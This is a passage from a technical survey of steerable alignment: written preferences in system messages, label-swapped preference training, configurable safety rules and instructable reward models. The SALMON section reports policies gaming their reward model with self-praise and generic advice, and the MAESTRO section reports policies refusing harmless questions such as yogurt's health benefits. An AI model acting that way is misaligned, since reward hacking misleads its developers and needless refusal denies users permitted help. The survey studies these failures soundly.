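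Janus's answers were also longer on average than those of Mistral 7B Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 Turbo, and about as long as the reference answers. Long answers are a poor starting point for a patient who wants something "slightly shorter than usual". Janus still beat Mistral 7B Instruct, 26.9% to 17.1%, on a general helpfulness benchmark that corrects for length, but the preference test has no such correction.

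The test compared Janus with general-purpose models but with no numeric-weight method. Lee and colleagues mention parameter averaging only when they discuss related work. Including it would have been awkward, because a typical test message combines four preferences, such as writing for a reader who knows basic programming, and each would first need its own reward model. We therefore can't tell from the study whether Janus serves a given user better than a weight vector would.

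### Two answers with opposite labels

Fine-tuning on good answers gives a model no examples of what to avoid. Lee and colleagues also trained a version of Janus on pairs of answers to the same request. The preferred answer was written for the given system message, and the rejected answer was written for a different one. This version scored 4.24. They also trained a reward model on such pairs.

Gallego (2025), in *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, extended this by using every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. A capable "teacher" model starts from a rubric, a detailed scoring guide for one quality, such as how unconventional a text is. It writes one answer aiming for an extremely high score and another aiming for a low one. It also condenses each target into a short system prompt. For example, one prompt asks for fragmented, illogical text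 full of unexpected connections, and its counterpart asks for clear, conventional prose. The strange answer is preferred under the first prompt and rejected under the second.

Both studies trained on their pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. The formula for the target policy in the previous section shows how this is possible. Let s be the system message, and solve the formula for the reward:

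r(s, x, y) = β · log(π(y|s, x) / π_ref(y|s, x)) + β · log Z(s, x)

The policy's own probabilities therefore imply a score for every answer. For two answers with the same s and x, subtracting the rejected answer's score from the preferred one's cancels the Z term as before and leaves a gap d. The assumption that turns score gaps into choices then gives a training loss of log(1 + e^−d) for each pair. DPO adjusts the policy to make this loss small.

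Suppose a policy's implied scores do not depend on the system prompt. The gap d between its scores for the strange answer and the conventional one is then the same under both of Gallego's prompts, but the labels are opposite. The two losses are log(1 + e^−d) and log(1 + e^d), and their sum is smallest at d = 0, where each is about 0.69, the loss from guessing. A policy with a gap of 3 under the first prompt and −3 under the second reduces each loss to 0.05. Swapping the labels thus removes any reward for preferring one style in general, so the policy can do better than guessing only by using the prompt.

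Gallego needed just 900 training examples, built from four rubrics with three target levels each. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the answers from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as correct if its score fell in the band its prompt called for: 40 or below, above 40 and up to 92.5, or above 92.5. Five open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters were correct 52% to 68% of the time before training and 76% to 83% afterwards. For Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-14B, the scores already closely followed the order of the targets before training, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, so training mostly moved their answers into the right bands.

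The test used the same rubrics and levels as the training, so it can't show whether the models would follow a fifth rubric. Gallego compared the trained models only with their untrained versions, not with a method that takes numbers. That comparison would have been natural, because "low", "moderate" and "extremely high" on a rubric are three points on a scale, put into words.

### Safety rules as text

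Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, studied written preferences that relax or tighten a model's safety rules. One of their examples is a games studio that allows fights, blood and dead bodies in its scripts but no severed limbs. Another is a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions that wants stories without alcohol. The customer describes its rules in a text called a safety config, which the model's provider reviews and puts in the system message. End users cannot write configs, because a malicious user could switch off protections. A weight on a single harmlessness axis would loosen or tighten all the rules together.

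To make training data, Zhang and colleagues sorted risky requests into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violation. Each training config is a text that allows some subset of these categories. There are 256 possible subsets, and the team wrote each one out using ten handwritten templates, for 2,560 texts. They paired every request with four configs, chosen so that some permitted what the request asked for and others did not. Then they collected answers from GPT-4o and from a copy they had fine-tuned to stop refusing.

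LLM judges listed the risks in each answer and whether it addressed the request. An answer received a small penalty for an allowed risk, a medium one for not addressing the request, and a large one for a forbidden risk. If a config allows violence and forbids privacy violations, a fight scene gets the small penalty, a refusal to write the scene gets the medium one, and a fight scene that includes a real person's address gets both the small and the large one. The small penalty discourages violence that the request doesn't need. Zhang and colleagues built 122,000 preference pairs from the total penalties and used them for supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

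They held three categories (weapons, drugs and sexual content) out of the training data to test configs that involve them. Their main measure scores each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, makes the score negative if the answer violates the config, and averages over all answers. A refusal counts as zero. The percentages below are for the configs with held-out categories.

| Model | Score, familiar configs | Score, new configs | Helpful and allowed | Helpful but forbidden |
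|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, config and five examples in the prompt | 0.217 | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after full training | 0.408 | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o, config in the prompt | 0.264 | 0.212 | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o after the supervised stage only | 0.361 | 0.288 | 50.8% | 16.5% |

The training more than doubled Llama's share of useful, permitted answers on new configs, but it also raised the share of forbidden answers from 3.0% to 8.0%. This increase is partly obscured in the combined score because a forbidden answer only cancels a useful one. A games studio might accept that tradeoff, but a publisher of children's books probably would not. After supervised fine-tuning alone, Llama gave forbidden answers 15.8% of the time on new configs, and DPO cut that to 8.0%. GPT-4o went through only supervised fine-tuning because OpenAI did not offer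 DPO to outside developers at the time.

Refusals explain only part of GPT-4o's low starting score. The copy that no longer refused gave forbidden answers 28.6% of the time on new configs, even with the config in its prompt. It followed ordinary instructions almost as well as the original, so the gap seems specific to safety rules.

The training configs came from templates, so to test the model on rules that a person would write, Zhang and colleagues asked safety specialists to draft five detailed configs, including the games studio's, with 40 test requests each. Human raters found 77.0% of the trained Llama model's answers helpful and allowed, and 8.0% helpful but forbidden. For a Llama model with supervised training, and with the config and five examples in its prompt, the figures were 64.5% and 23.5%. The results cover only 200 requests, but they are probably the best evidence in the study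 that the training carries over to real rules. Training lowered the average score on four benchmarks of general ability only slightly, from 75.2 to 74.3.

### What one-sided training takes away

Lee and colleagues could only guess why open models ignored preferences in the system message. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested a related idea in a controlled experiment. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, whose two answers express opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one end. At regular points in training, they explicitly told the models to answer from one end and then from the other, and they counted a question as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

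All three models were highly steerable at first, but as training went on, they increasingly chose the answer they had been trained towards, whichever end the prompt asked for. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and it was faster when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker. It also happened on questions about work and family, which Dierking and colleagues had kept out of training. When the models answered in their own words, they stayed steerable for longer but eventually lost that ability too.

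A model that fails in this way may no longer be able to tell which answer fits the description, or it may be able to tell and still give the other answer. To distinguish these explanations, Dierking and colleagues asked the model only to identify the matching answer. It also failed at this on most of the questions where steering had failed. Further fine-tuning on identification questions alone restored much of the lost steerability and left the model's default answers mostly unchanged.

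Dierking and colleagues trained one value at a time on a deliberately one-sided signal, and they do not claim that their experiment describes deployed models, whose training mixes many objectives. The experiment does suggest why the pairs used by Lee and colleagues and by Gallego are useful. In these pairs, an answer that loses under one system message wins under another, so the training never pushes the model consistently towards one side.

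### Real users' preferences, and other training signals

In all of these studies, the preferences came from a language model or from the researchers. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) instead uses PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people described how they wanted an AI system to behave before they talked to several models. Its researchers kept 1,167 users after excluding 198 whose preferences asked for sources or verification and 31 who mainly wanted capabilities such as web browsing or memory across conversations. They grouped users by whether they preferred warm or impersonal responses, and concise or thorough ones, and wrote a "persona card" for each group. Each card describes one of these two axes and stays fixed during training.

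The cards are text, but they work much like reward axes that a developer chose in advance. A person who wrote three careful sentences about tone is represented by the card for "warm". About one in seven of the original users asked for sources, but no card covers that request. *PRISM-X* (2026) keeps more of the individual's own words. One of its system-message templates gives the model only the user's demographic details, while another adds the user's stated preferences and a summary of what they chose in past conversations.

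Another approach rewards a model for reaching the right answer from a stated point of view. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B write out their reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that matched a known label. On two datasets of values and opinions, this beat the other training methods tested and GPT-4.1, a much stronger general model. On one dataset, Llama needed only 10–20% of the training samples to match the other methods. The approach requires questions whose correct answer from each perspective is already known, and no such answer exists for how gently to explain a hospital letter.

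The Janus data are also useful without any change to the policy. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, froze the language model and trained a small add-on on about 65,000 of the Janus preference pairs. The add-on keeps the system message separate from the rest of the text and scores how well each possible next token fits it. At every step, the system takes the model's most likely tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

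ℓ(v) + λ_r · r(v) + λ_c · Δ(v).

Here ℓ(v) is the model's own score for token v, and r(v) is the add-on's score. Δ(v) is how much the system message raises the model's score for v compared with a neutral message. λ_r and λ_c set how strongly each signal counts, so the strength of a written preference can be adjusted.

On Lee and colleagues' test, the average rose from 3.25 to 3.95 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 3.91 to 4.32 for Llama 3.1 8B. The judge was GPT-4o mini, so these scores aren't comparable with Janus's 4.17. The smallest model gained the most. Kim and colleagues report the best result for all 15 combinations of model and test part.

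A model can also learn a preference that nobody wrote down as an instruction. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) updated Qwen3-8B from a simulated user's follow-up messages. A judge preferred the updated model's answers more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. Unlike a system message, this method requires changing the model's parameters for each user. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends combining prompts for the immediate context with training for stable long-term preferences.

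### Following written preferences without special training

Recent general-purpose models need little special training to follow a clear preference placed right next to the request. Dierking and colleagues' three models followed a stated value reliably until one-sided training damaged that ability, and Llama 3 70B Instruct outscored Janus in 2024. Models fail mostly when the preference conflicts with their earlier training, as with GPT-4o and the safety configs, or when the user mentions it once and the conversation moves on.

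The second problem was severe in early 2025. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tested models on 3,000 pairs of preferences and questions. Without a reminder, the models followed the preference less than 10% of the time in ten-turn conversations of about 3,000 tokens.

In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test on newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They invented 100 users with 13 preferences each and hid the preferences in conversation histories of up to 247,000 tokens. Sometimes a user stated a preference outright, and sometimes the model had to infer it from complaints and remarks spread over several sessions. Performance fell significantly as the histories grew longer and the preferences became less explicit.

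Question format also affected the results. The models scored well above chance on multiple-choice questions, but their scores were typically lower and closer to chance when Guo and colleagues showed them one option at a time and asked whether it suited the user. The researchers suspect that the models had been picking the option that looked different from the others, without using the preference at all. Because the users are synthetic and the preferences are in the chat history, the study is a better guide to how well a model remembers preferences than to how it treats a system message, which the provider can place before every conversation.

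Models also differ in how much weight they give to stated preferences. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), AI agents predicted people's choices from their stated preferences, their past choices, or both. When the two conflicted, agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 followed the stated preference significantly more often than agents based on GPT-5.4. The researchers connect this with Anthropic's training, which they describe as explicitly prioritizing users' stated goals. Comparing two finished models can't show that this training caused the difference, but the same written preference may have more effect with one provider's model than with another's.

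## Reward models that take their criterion as text

An ordinary reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one score, r(x, y). An instructable reward model also takes a criterion c, written in plain language, and returns r(x, y | c). The criterion might be "explain every medical term" or "never soften bad news", and the same response can score high under one and low under the other. A developer can use such a model to train a policy towards a written preference without first collecting comparisons and building a reward axis for it.

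### The mixture inside a single score

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an ordinary reward model computes its score. A language model processes the prompt and the response together, and one linear layer converts its internal state at the last token into a number. In the paper's example, the prompt asks what mitochondria do. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave 1.23 to a short, correct answer and −0.92 to a long one that described protein synthesis instead. A reader cannot tell from these scores whether the first answer scored higher for its accuracy or its brevity.

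Huo and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict qualities of a response from that internal state. With the reward model RM-Gemma-2B, the classifiers distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with 74.5% accuracy, but harmful from harmless ones with only 54.5%. With a Gemma model that had no reward training, accuracy was 58.8% for correctness and 68.7% for harmlessness. The preference data behind RM-Gemma-2B may have rewarded correctness much more consistently than harmlessness.

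Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, trace the problem to missing context. Human annotators agree on only about 65% of comparisons, partly because each has to guess who is asking and why. Ideally, a score without context would be an average over the possible contexts z:

r(x, y) = Σ p(z | x) · r(x, y | z)

Here p(z | x) is the probability that prompt x comes from someone in context z. This is a weighted sum like the one over reward axes, but the weights come from the annotators' assumptions, not from a user. Nobody can read or change them after training.

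In practice, training does not even produce that average. Suppose 70% of annotators picture a nurse reading the kidney letter, and 30% picture a frightened patient. The nurse would score the detailed answer 1 point above the plain one, and the patient would score the plain answer 5 points above the detailed one, so the plain answer leads by 0.8 on average. But an annotator can only pick one of the two answers, however large the difference in score. Under the usual formula, those picturing the nurse choose the detailed answer 73% of the time, and those picturing the patient choose it less than 1% of the time. The detailed answer therefore wins 51.4% of all comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them scores it slightly higher. Pitis and colleagues note that ordinary training follows the Borda rule, which ranks options by how often they win.

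Putting "the reader is a frightened patient" into the input means the reward model doesn't have to infer who the reader is. But this helps only if the model uses the text, and training on ordinary comparisons does little to teach it to do so.

### SALMON: labels that depend on the principle

In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built an early instructable reward model from synthetic preferences. An assistant based on LLaMA-2 70B wrote two responses to each of 9,800 prompts. It then compared each pair on one written principle at a time, such as conciseness or ethics, by answering A or B. The margin was the difference between the log-probabilities of the two letters. Language models can favour an option because of its position, so the team repeated each comparison with the responses swapped and averaged the results.

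To make a training example, the system draws a few principles at random and negates some of them. The principle with the largest margin determines which response counts as better. The paper gives an example with these scores:

| Principle | Response A | Response B | Winner, all principles positive | Winner, ethics negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | A by 1 | A by 1 |
| Ethical | 3 | 5 | B by 2 | A by 2 |
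| Specific | 6 | 5 | A by 1 | A by 1 |
| Training label | | | B | A |

Both cases use the same two responses, so the reward model can fit both cases only by using the text of the principles, as with Gallego's swapped labels.

During reinforcement learning, the reward model received three randomly chosen principles for each prompt. In early runs, the policy learned to raise its score without improving its answers, by offering general advice in place of solutions, praising its own responses and adding lessons nobody had requested. Sun and colleagues wrote one extra principle against each habit and kept the same reward model, where a developer would normally collect new human comparisons and retrain it.

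They tested the principle that discourages self-praise on Anthropic's human comparisons of helpful answers, after adding a sentence of self-praise designed to fool the reward model. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the reward model chose the same answer as the human.

| Principles in the reward model's input | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Helpfulness comparisons with self-praise added |
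|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 72.1% | 64.1% | 17.3% |
| Safety | 59.2% | 71.2% | 15.0% |
| Against the three habits | 69.8% | 66.9% | 89.8% |

Changing the text raised accuracy on the self-praise test from 15.0% to 89.8%, with no retraining and little loss on the ordinary comparisons. An ordinary reward model from the same project, without principles, scored 56.3% on that test, so the instructable model was much easier to fool until someone noticed the problem and wrote a rule against it.

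Sun and colleagues still used numeric weights alongside their written principles. They thought their synthetic preferences sometimes failed to favor the more helpful response, so they added a length term to the reward, equal to the number of tokens divided by 1,024, multiplied by 5 for general questions and by −2 for reasoning questions. A 512-token answer thus gained 2.5 points on a general question and lost 1 on a reasoning question, regardless of the principles. They also list conflicts between principles as an unsolved problem that can produce unexpected results.

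### Comparisons that only the context can settle

SALMON's tests don't show how well the model follows principles in general, because most ordinary comparisons have a winner that is better under almost any criterion. Pitis and colleagues therefore built a dataset of "reasonable preference reversals". Each item has one prompt, two responses and two contexts, and the preferred response differs between the contexts. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, a criterion about verified nutritional facts favours the response that covers nutrition and history, while one about the food industry favours the response that covers economics. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data, and people agreed with its labels on at least 95% of a small sample.

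Without the context, every model scored about 50%, as expected. With a one-sentence criterion, GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90.1% of the time, and an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model did so 86.7% of the time. Fine-tuning the smaller model on about 34,000 examples, many of them reversals, raised its accuracy to 98.5%. The Janus system messages were a fairer test because the model had not been trained on them. On these, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%, compared with 64.0% for GPT-4 Turbo.

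Pitis and colleagues also separate two kinds of mistake. Let Δ be the true difference between two responses' scores, and let Δ̂ be the reward model's estimate. If the true context is c and the model assumes ĉ, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term is the error the model would make even with the right context. The second is the change in its estimate caused by assuming the wrong context. The bound follows from adding and subtracting Δ̂_c, the estimate under the true context. If a reward model judges the kidney letter well when it is given the right reader, all that remains is to find out who the reader is, and the user may be able to say that in a sentence.

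One experiment shows both kinds of mistake. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test comparisons on behalf of five invented users. The fine-tuned reward model matched 52.8% of these labels with no profile and 80.3% with the user's true profile. When GPT-4 Turbo had to infer the profile from a few of the user's choices, the reward model matched 63.7% with two choices and 76.2% with 32. So with 32 choices, the imperfect profile lowered the match rate by about 4 points, while the reward model missed nearly 20% of the labels even with the true profile. Some of those mismatches probably come from noise in the labels, because GPT-4 Turbo matched only 73.8% of its own labels when it scored the responses one at a time.

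Lee and colleagues trained a similar reward model on the preference pairs from the Janus data, but used it to select answers instead of to train a policy. Janus wrote 64 answers to each request, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score for the given system message. The average score rose from 4.14 to 4.28 out of 5 with the version of Janus trained on a third of the data, and from 4.24 to 4.31 with the DPO version. One reward model could thus score answers for hundreds of different system messages. However, the gains are no larger than the noise in this test's scores, and one of the test's five parts did not improve for the first version. Generating 64 answers per request is also a lot of computation for a gain of 0.14 points.

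### RewardAnything

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *RewardAnything* that SALMON's reward model and its training data were never released, and that nobody had systematically tested how such a model handles new principles. They trained their own, starting from Qwen3-8B, and built a benchmark for it.

The model takes a principle, a prompt and a list of candidate responses. It writes its reasoning, then a score for each response and a ranking from best to worst. Ranking ten candidates takes one pass, whereas comparing every pair would take 45.

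Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style, and kept 50 of them out of training. For the benchmark, ten language models answered each prompt while trying to follow the principle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored and ranked the answers independently. An algorithm kept the longest ordering in which enough judges, for example three of the four, agreed on the order of each pair. A similar process produced the training data, which contains about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

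Training treats the reward model as a policy. For each list, the model writes several evaluations, and each receives a reward equal to 0.15 times a format score plus 0.85 times an accuracy score. Training makes evaluations more likely if they receive a higher reward than others in their group. Worse errors lower the accuracy score more. If the judges gave three answers scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the top two lowers it more than swapping the bottom two. Scores that are nearly right get partial credit.

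For the RABench benchmark, two annotators checked every consensus ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept the 1,002 that both accepted. All results below are for the 50 principles that were not used to train RewardAnything.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| RewardAnything, no written reasoning at the time of use | 73.9% |
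| RewardAnything, trained on pairs instead of lists | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything, no principles in training or use | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything, supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3% |
| Three ordinary reward models | 63.0% to 71.4% |

An 8-billion-parameter model nearly matches GPT-4.1 on new principles, which is a strong result, and about 8 points of its score come from the reasoning step. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data made the model worse than it was before any training. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model memorised the examples.

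The version of RewardAnything that never saw a principle still ranked 67.4% of pairs correctly, compared with about 50% for the equivalent test on Pitis and colleagues' data. Many of RABench's better answers must therefore be better by any standard, perhaps because stronger models wrote them, and only about 14 points of RewardAnything's score come from the principle. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped to set the correct rankings, which may inflate their own scores. The new principles have the same writers and the same five categories as the training ones, so the benchmark tests new principles only of familiar kinds.

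Yu and colleagues also tried a longer principle unlike those in the collection. It required the policy to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives, and avoid refusing safe requests. They trained Qwen3-8B on this principle with 2,000 prompts and no human comparisons, using RewardAnything as the only source of reward. The trained model refused safe requests slightly less often than before and still refused most unsafe ones, but its refusals were warmer and offered more alternatives, as the principle required. Because the experiment covered only one principle and one policy, it illustrates the method more than it tests it.

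### When general quality or length outweighs the criterion

A reward model can receive a criterion and still score responses by general quality. Pitis and colleagues tested for this with a perverse criterion that asked the judge to look for bad examples and rate poor responses higher. A model that followed it would usually choose the response the dataset marks as worse, so its agreement with the dataset should fall far below 50%.

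| Model | Preference Bench, no criterion | Preference Bench, poor responses wanted | Chatbot Arena, poor responses wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88.3% | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| Ordinary 7B reward model | 89.4% | 50.5% | 64.8% |
| The same model after context training | 91.3% | 29.3% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.6% | 30.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4% | 30.9% | 39.3% |

The instruction made almost no difference to Llama 3 8B Instruct on Preference Bench. Even the context-trained model, which had done very well on reversals, agreed with the dataset only 51.8% of the time on real conversations from Chatbot Arena, which is about chance. It had learned to choose between two reasonable preferences, and its training apparently did not cover unreasonable ones. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones already did much better, so newer judges may well fail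 this test less often.

A response's length can also sway a reward model. RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, includes "hard" cases in which a correct, concise answer competes with an incorrect one that is longer and better formatted. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the widely used reward model Skywork-Reward chose correctly in 89.3% of the easy cases and 52.6% of the hard ones. Another model, based on Mistral 7B, chose correctly in 35.3% of the hard cases, so it usually preferred the wrong answer.

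Yu and colleagues argue that a developer can switch off this bias by writing down what matters. Given a principle that put accuracy ahead of length and presentation, RewardAnything scored 84.4% on the hard cases, against 69.5% for GPT-4.1. The researchers say they gave the other models the same principle, though they took some of the comparison figures from earlier papers. The result agrees with SALMON's on self-praise. In both cases, however, the researchers already knew which bias to name, and a developer who hasn't noticed that the policy is growing verbose would have no reason to write a rule against it.

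### Sensitivity to wording

How well a reward model follows a preference depends partly on how the user expresses it. Pitis and colleagues wrote each of their contexts both as a direct criterion ("uses a formal and professional tone...") and as a scenario describing who needed the answer and why. On the same responses, GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.1% with the criteria and 74.8% with the scenarios. Fine-tuning on both forms nearly closed the gap, with scores of 98.5% and 96.2%. A patient who writes "my daughter is nine and will read this" is describing a scenario, so the 2024 judges would probably have served that patient less well than one who asked for short words.

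Yu and colleagues tested RewardAnything on the hard cases of RM-Bench with different principles. Its accuracy was 82.5% with "Focus solely on correctness" and 81.6% with a principle that considered length only between equally correct answers. Accuracy was notably lower when the principle treated length and correctness as equally important. "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" could do worse than the nearly empty "Good responses are preferred". A principle that added rules for resolving conflicts, such as that a correct, concise answer always beats an incorrect, detailed one, did better than both.

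RewardAnything loses some of these marks because the principle left the decision open, not because the model misread it. "Accurate and detailed" does ask for detail, and it doesn't specify whether an accurate answer should beat a detailed one, but the benchmark counts the accurate answer as correct. The evidence also covers one model, one benchmark and eight principles. Still, a user who lists two good qualities and expects the reward model to balance them sensibly is likely to be disappointed.

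### Rubrics and the return of weights

One remedy is to split the preference into a rubric, a list of separate criteria that a judge can check one at a time. Each criterion can be worth a number of points. Suppose the patient's rubric for the kidney letter has three criteria, with points invented for this example. A blunt answer gives the bad news directly but is long and full of unexplained terms. A softened answer is short and clear but says only that the kidneys are "a little slow".

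| Criterion | Blunt answer | Softened answer | Equal points | Unequal points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that kidney function is far below normal | Yes | No | 1 | 5 |
| Explains every medical term | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Stays under 100 words | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Total for the blunt answer | | | 1 | 5 |
| Total for the softened answer | | | 2 | 4 |

The criteria and the judge's verdicts are the same in both columns, but the winner changes. With equal points, the patient gets the softened answer, which breaks the rule they cared about most. Dividing 5, 2 and 2 by their sum gives the weight vector (0.56, 0.22, 0.22), so the rubric is a weighted sum with reward axes written as sentences. The user can add an axis by writing a sentence, but someone still has to choose the weights. If the two smaller criteria were worth 3 points each, the softened answer would win again, by 6 to 5.

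A strict order of priority avoids numbers. The principle "First state the result honestly, and only then consider plainness and length" always selects the blunt answer here, and RewardAnything's best principle worked in this way. However, even the smallest advantage on the top criterion then outweighs everything below it. SALMON's training labels instead followed the principle with the largest margin and ignored the others.

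Writing a good rubric takes effort. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) automates the work for image generation and editing, starting from pairs of images in which people preferred one. For each pair, a model that processes both images and text writes five candidate rubrics explaining why the preferred image is better. A separate step checks whether a judge using each rubric would choose the image people preferred. If not, the model revises the rubric, and the system discards it after a set number of failures. A language model then merges the surviving rubrics into one organised document, which is used for every later prompt in that task.

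In the paper's tests, several judges agreed with human preferences more often when given the merged rubric. On a large set of human comparisons of generated images, agreement rose from 67.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 72.4% to 76.1% for GPT-5, and from 76.6% to 78.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gains on the other three tests ranged from about 2 to 6 points, so even strong recent judges benefited from written criteria. The check is a fairly weak safeguard, though, because a rubric passes if it reproduces the choice for one pair, and a criterion can do that by describing an accidental feature of the better image.

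The merged rubric lists criteria without assigning them points. The judge applies all of them and returns a single verdict, and training gives the winning image a fixed reward and the losing one a fixed penalty. The judge therefore still has to weigh faithfulness to the prompt against composition when they conflict, and the relative weight it gives them isn't written down anywhere.

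## Which preferences outside the training data each interface can reach

Adding a sentence to a rubric or a system message takes seconds, but the policy may not act on it. Failure is more likely the further the request is from what the policy was trained on. A new weighting of known axes is usually closest to that training, and an axis the developer never considered is usually furthest from it.

### New weightings

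A developer cannot train on every possible weight vector, so a conditioned policy has to treat nearby vectors alike. How well this works depends on which vectors come up in training. Drawing them uniformly leaves the extremes almost empty when there are many axes. With K axes, the chance that a uniform draw puts more than 0.9 of the weight on a single axis is K × 0.1^(K−1), which is 20% for two axes, 3% for three and 0.05% for five. In a five-axis system, a patient who cares about almost nothing except plain words needs a weight vector this concentrated on one axis, which comes up in only about one of every 2,000 draws.

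Training can sacrifice reward at rare weightings because it maximizes the average reward across weightings. Lee and colleagues prove this for a simple case in the MAESTRO paper (October 2026). Suppose a change to the policy adds 0.5 to the reward at 90% of weightings and subtracts 0.5 at the other 10%. The average rises by 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, so training favours the change. In general, if a share ε of weightings loses Δ and the rest gain Δ, the average changes by (1 − 2ε)Δ, which is positive when ε is below 0.5.

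A developer could sample the hard weightings more often, but which ones are hard depends on the axes. Lee and colleagues tried three fixed sampling schemes on Anthropic's dialogue data. Sampling mostly near equal weights worked best when the axes were harmlessness and helpfulness, and worst when they were humour and helpfulness.

MAESTRO therefore changes the sampling as training proceeds. It draws weight vectors from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over non-negative numbers that sum to one, with one parameter α_i per axis. If every parameter is 1, the sampling is uniform. Larger values concentrate the draws near the middle, and smaller ones push them towards the edges. In each round, the system draws eight weight vectors, writes a response under each and computes the weighted reward R. It then updates each parameter:

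α_i ← α_i · exp(−η · g_i), where g_i is the average of (R − R̄) · (log w_i − m_i)

R̄ is the average reward in the batch, m_i is the average of log w_i under the current distribution, and η sets the step size. If the policy did badly when axis i had an unusually high weight, g_i is negative, so α_i grows and later draws put more weight on that axis. The policy then trains on 64 prompts with weights from the updated distribution, and the cycle repeats. The system uses a distribution because the single worst weighting, though simpler to train on, would change abruptly as the policy improved. When updating α, the system replaces each raw reward with a smoothed rank within the batch, so a reward model that outputs large numbers cannot determine which weightings count as hard.

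Lee and colleagues started every method from LLaMA-2 7B and tested it at eleven evenly spaced weightings for each pair of axes. The table gives each method's weighted reward at the weighting where it performed worst, averaged over five random seeds. Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups that trains each expert on a mixture of rewards. The first two pairs use BeaverTails, a set of mostly risky questions, and the third uses summaries of Reddit posts. The training costs are for the first pair.

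| Method | GPU-hours | Harmless–helpful | Humour–helpful | Summary quality–faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 0.760 | 1.084 | −0.282 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 0.407 | 0.665 | −0.184 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 0.293 | 0.349 | −0.274 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 0.315 | 0.196 | −0.618 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 0.024 | −0.049 | −0.244 |

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO matched or beat eleven separate policies, one trained for each weighting, which together took 101.94 GPU-hours to train. It had no such lead on summaries, where the axes barely conflict. The two reward models for summaries agreed on which of two responses was better 43.6% of the time, fairly close to chance, compared with 26.1% for harmlessness and helpfulness. With so little conflict, changing the weights involves little trade-off, and there is no hard region for the sampler to find.

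The sampler also targets weightings with low rewards, which may not have large shortfalls. A weighting may score low because no answer could do well on it, and extra training there would be wasted. MAESTRO's advantage over the fixed sampling schemes was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness but much larger for humour and helpfulness, so the sampler probably explains only part of the lead in the table. The test weightings were also not very new, because training paired each of about 30,000 prompts with a fresh weight vector, and a setting such as 30/70 almost certainly had close neighbours among them.

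A policy can handle every weighting and still serve users badly if one of its reward models is faulty. Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with reward models that none of the methods had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind, apparently because it had overfitted to the original reward models. The rescoring also showed that the harmlessness reward model for the dialogue data rewarded refusals of innocent questions, so at high harmlessness weights the policies refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt.

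Meta-Aligner (April 2026) normally trains with weights that a small network proposes for each prompt. When Xu and colleagues instead computed the weights from the reward scores of the policy's own answers, the results were worse than with random weights. They also found that at some settings of Rewards-in-Context, raising the weight on an axis lowered that axis's score. They report plotted curves for models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters but no table, and every test weighted axes already covered in training.

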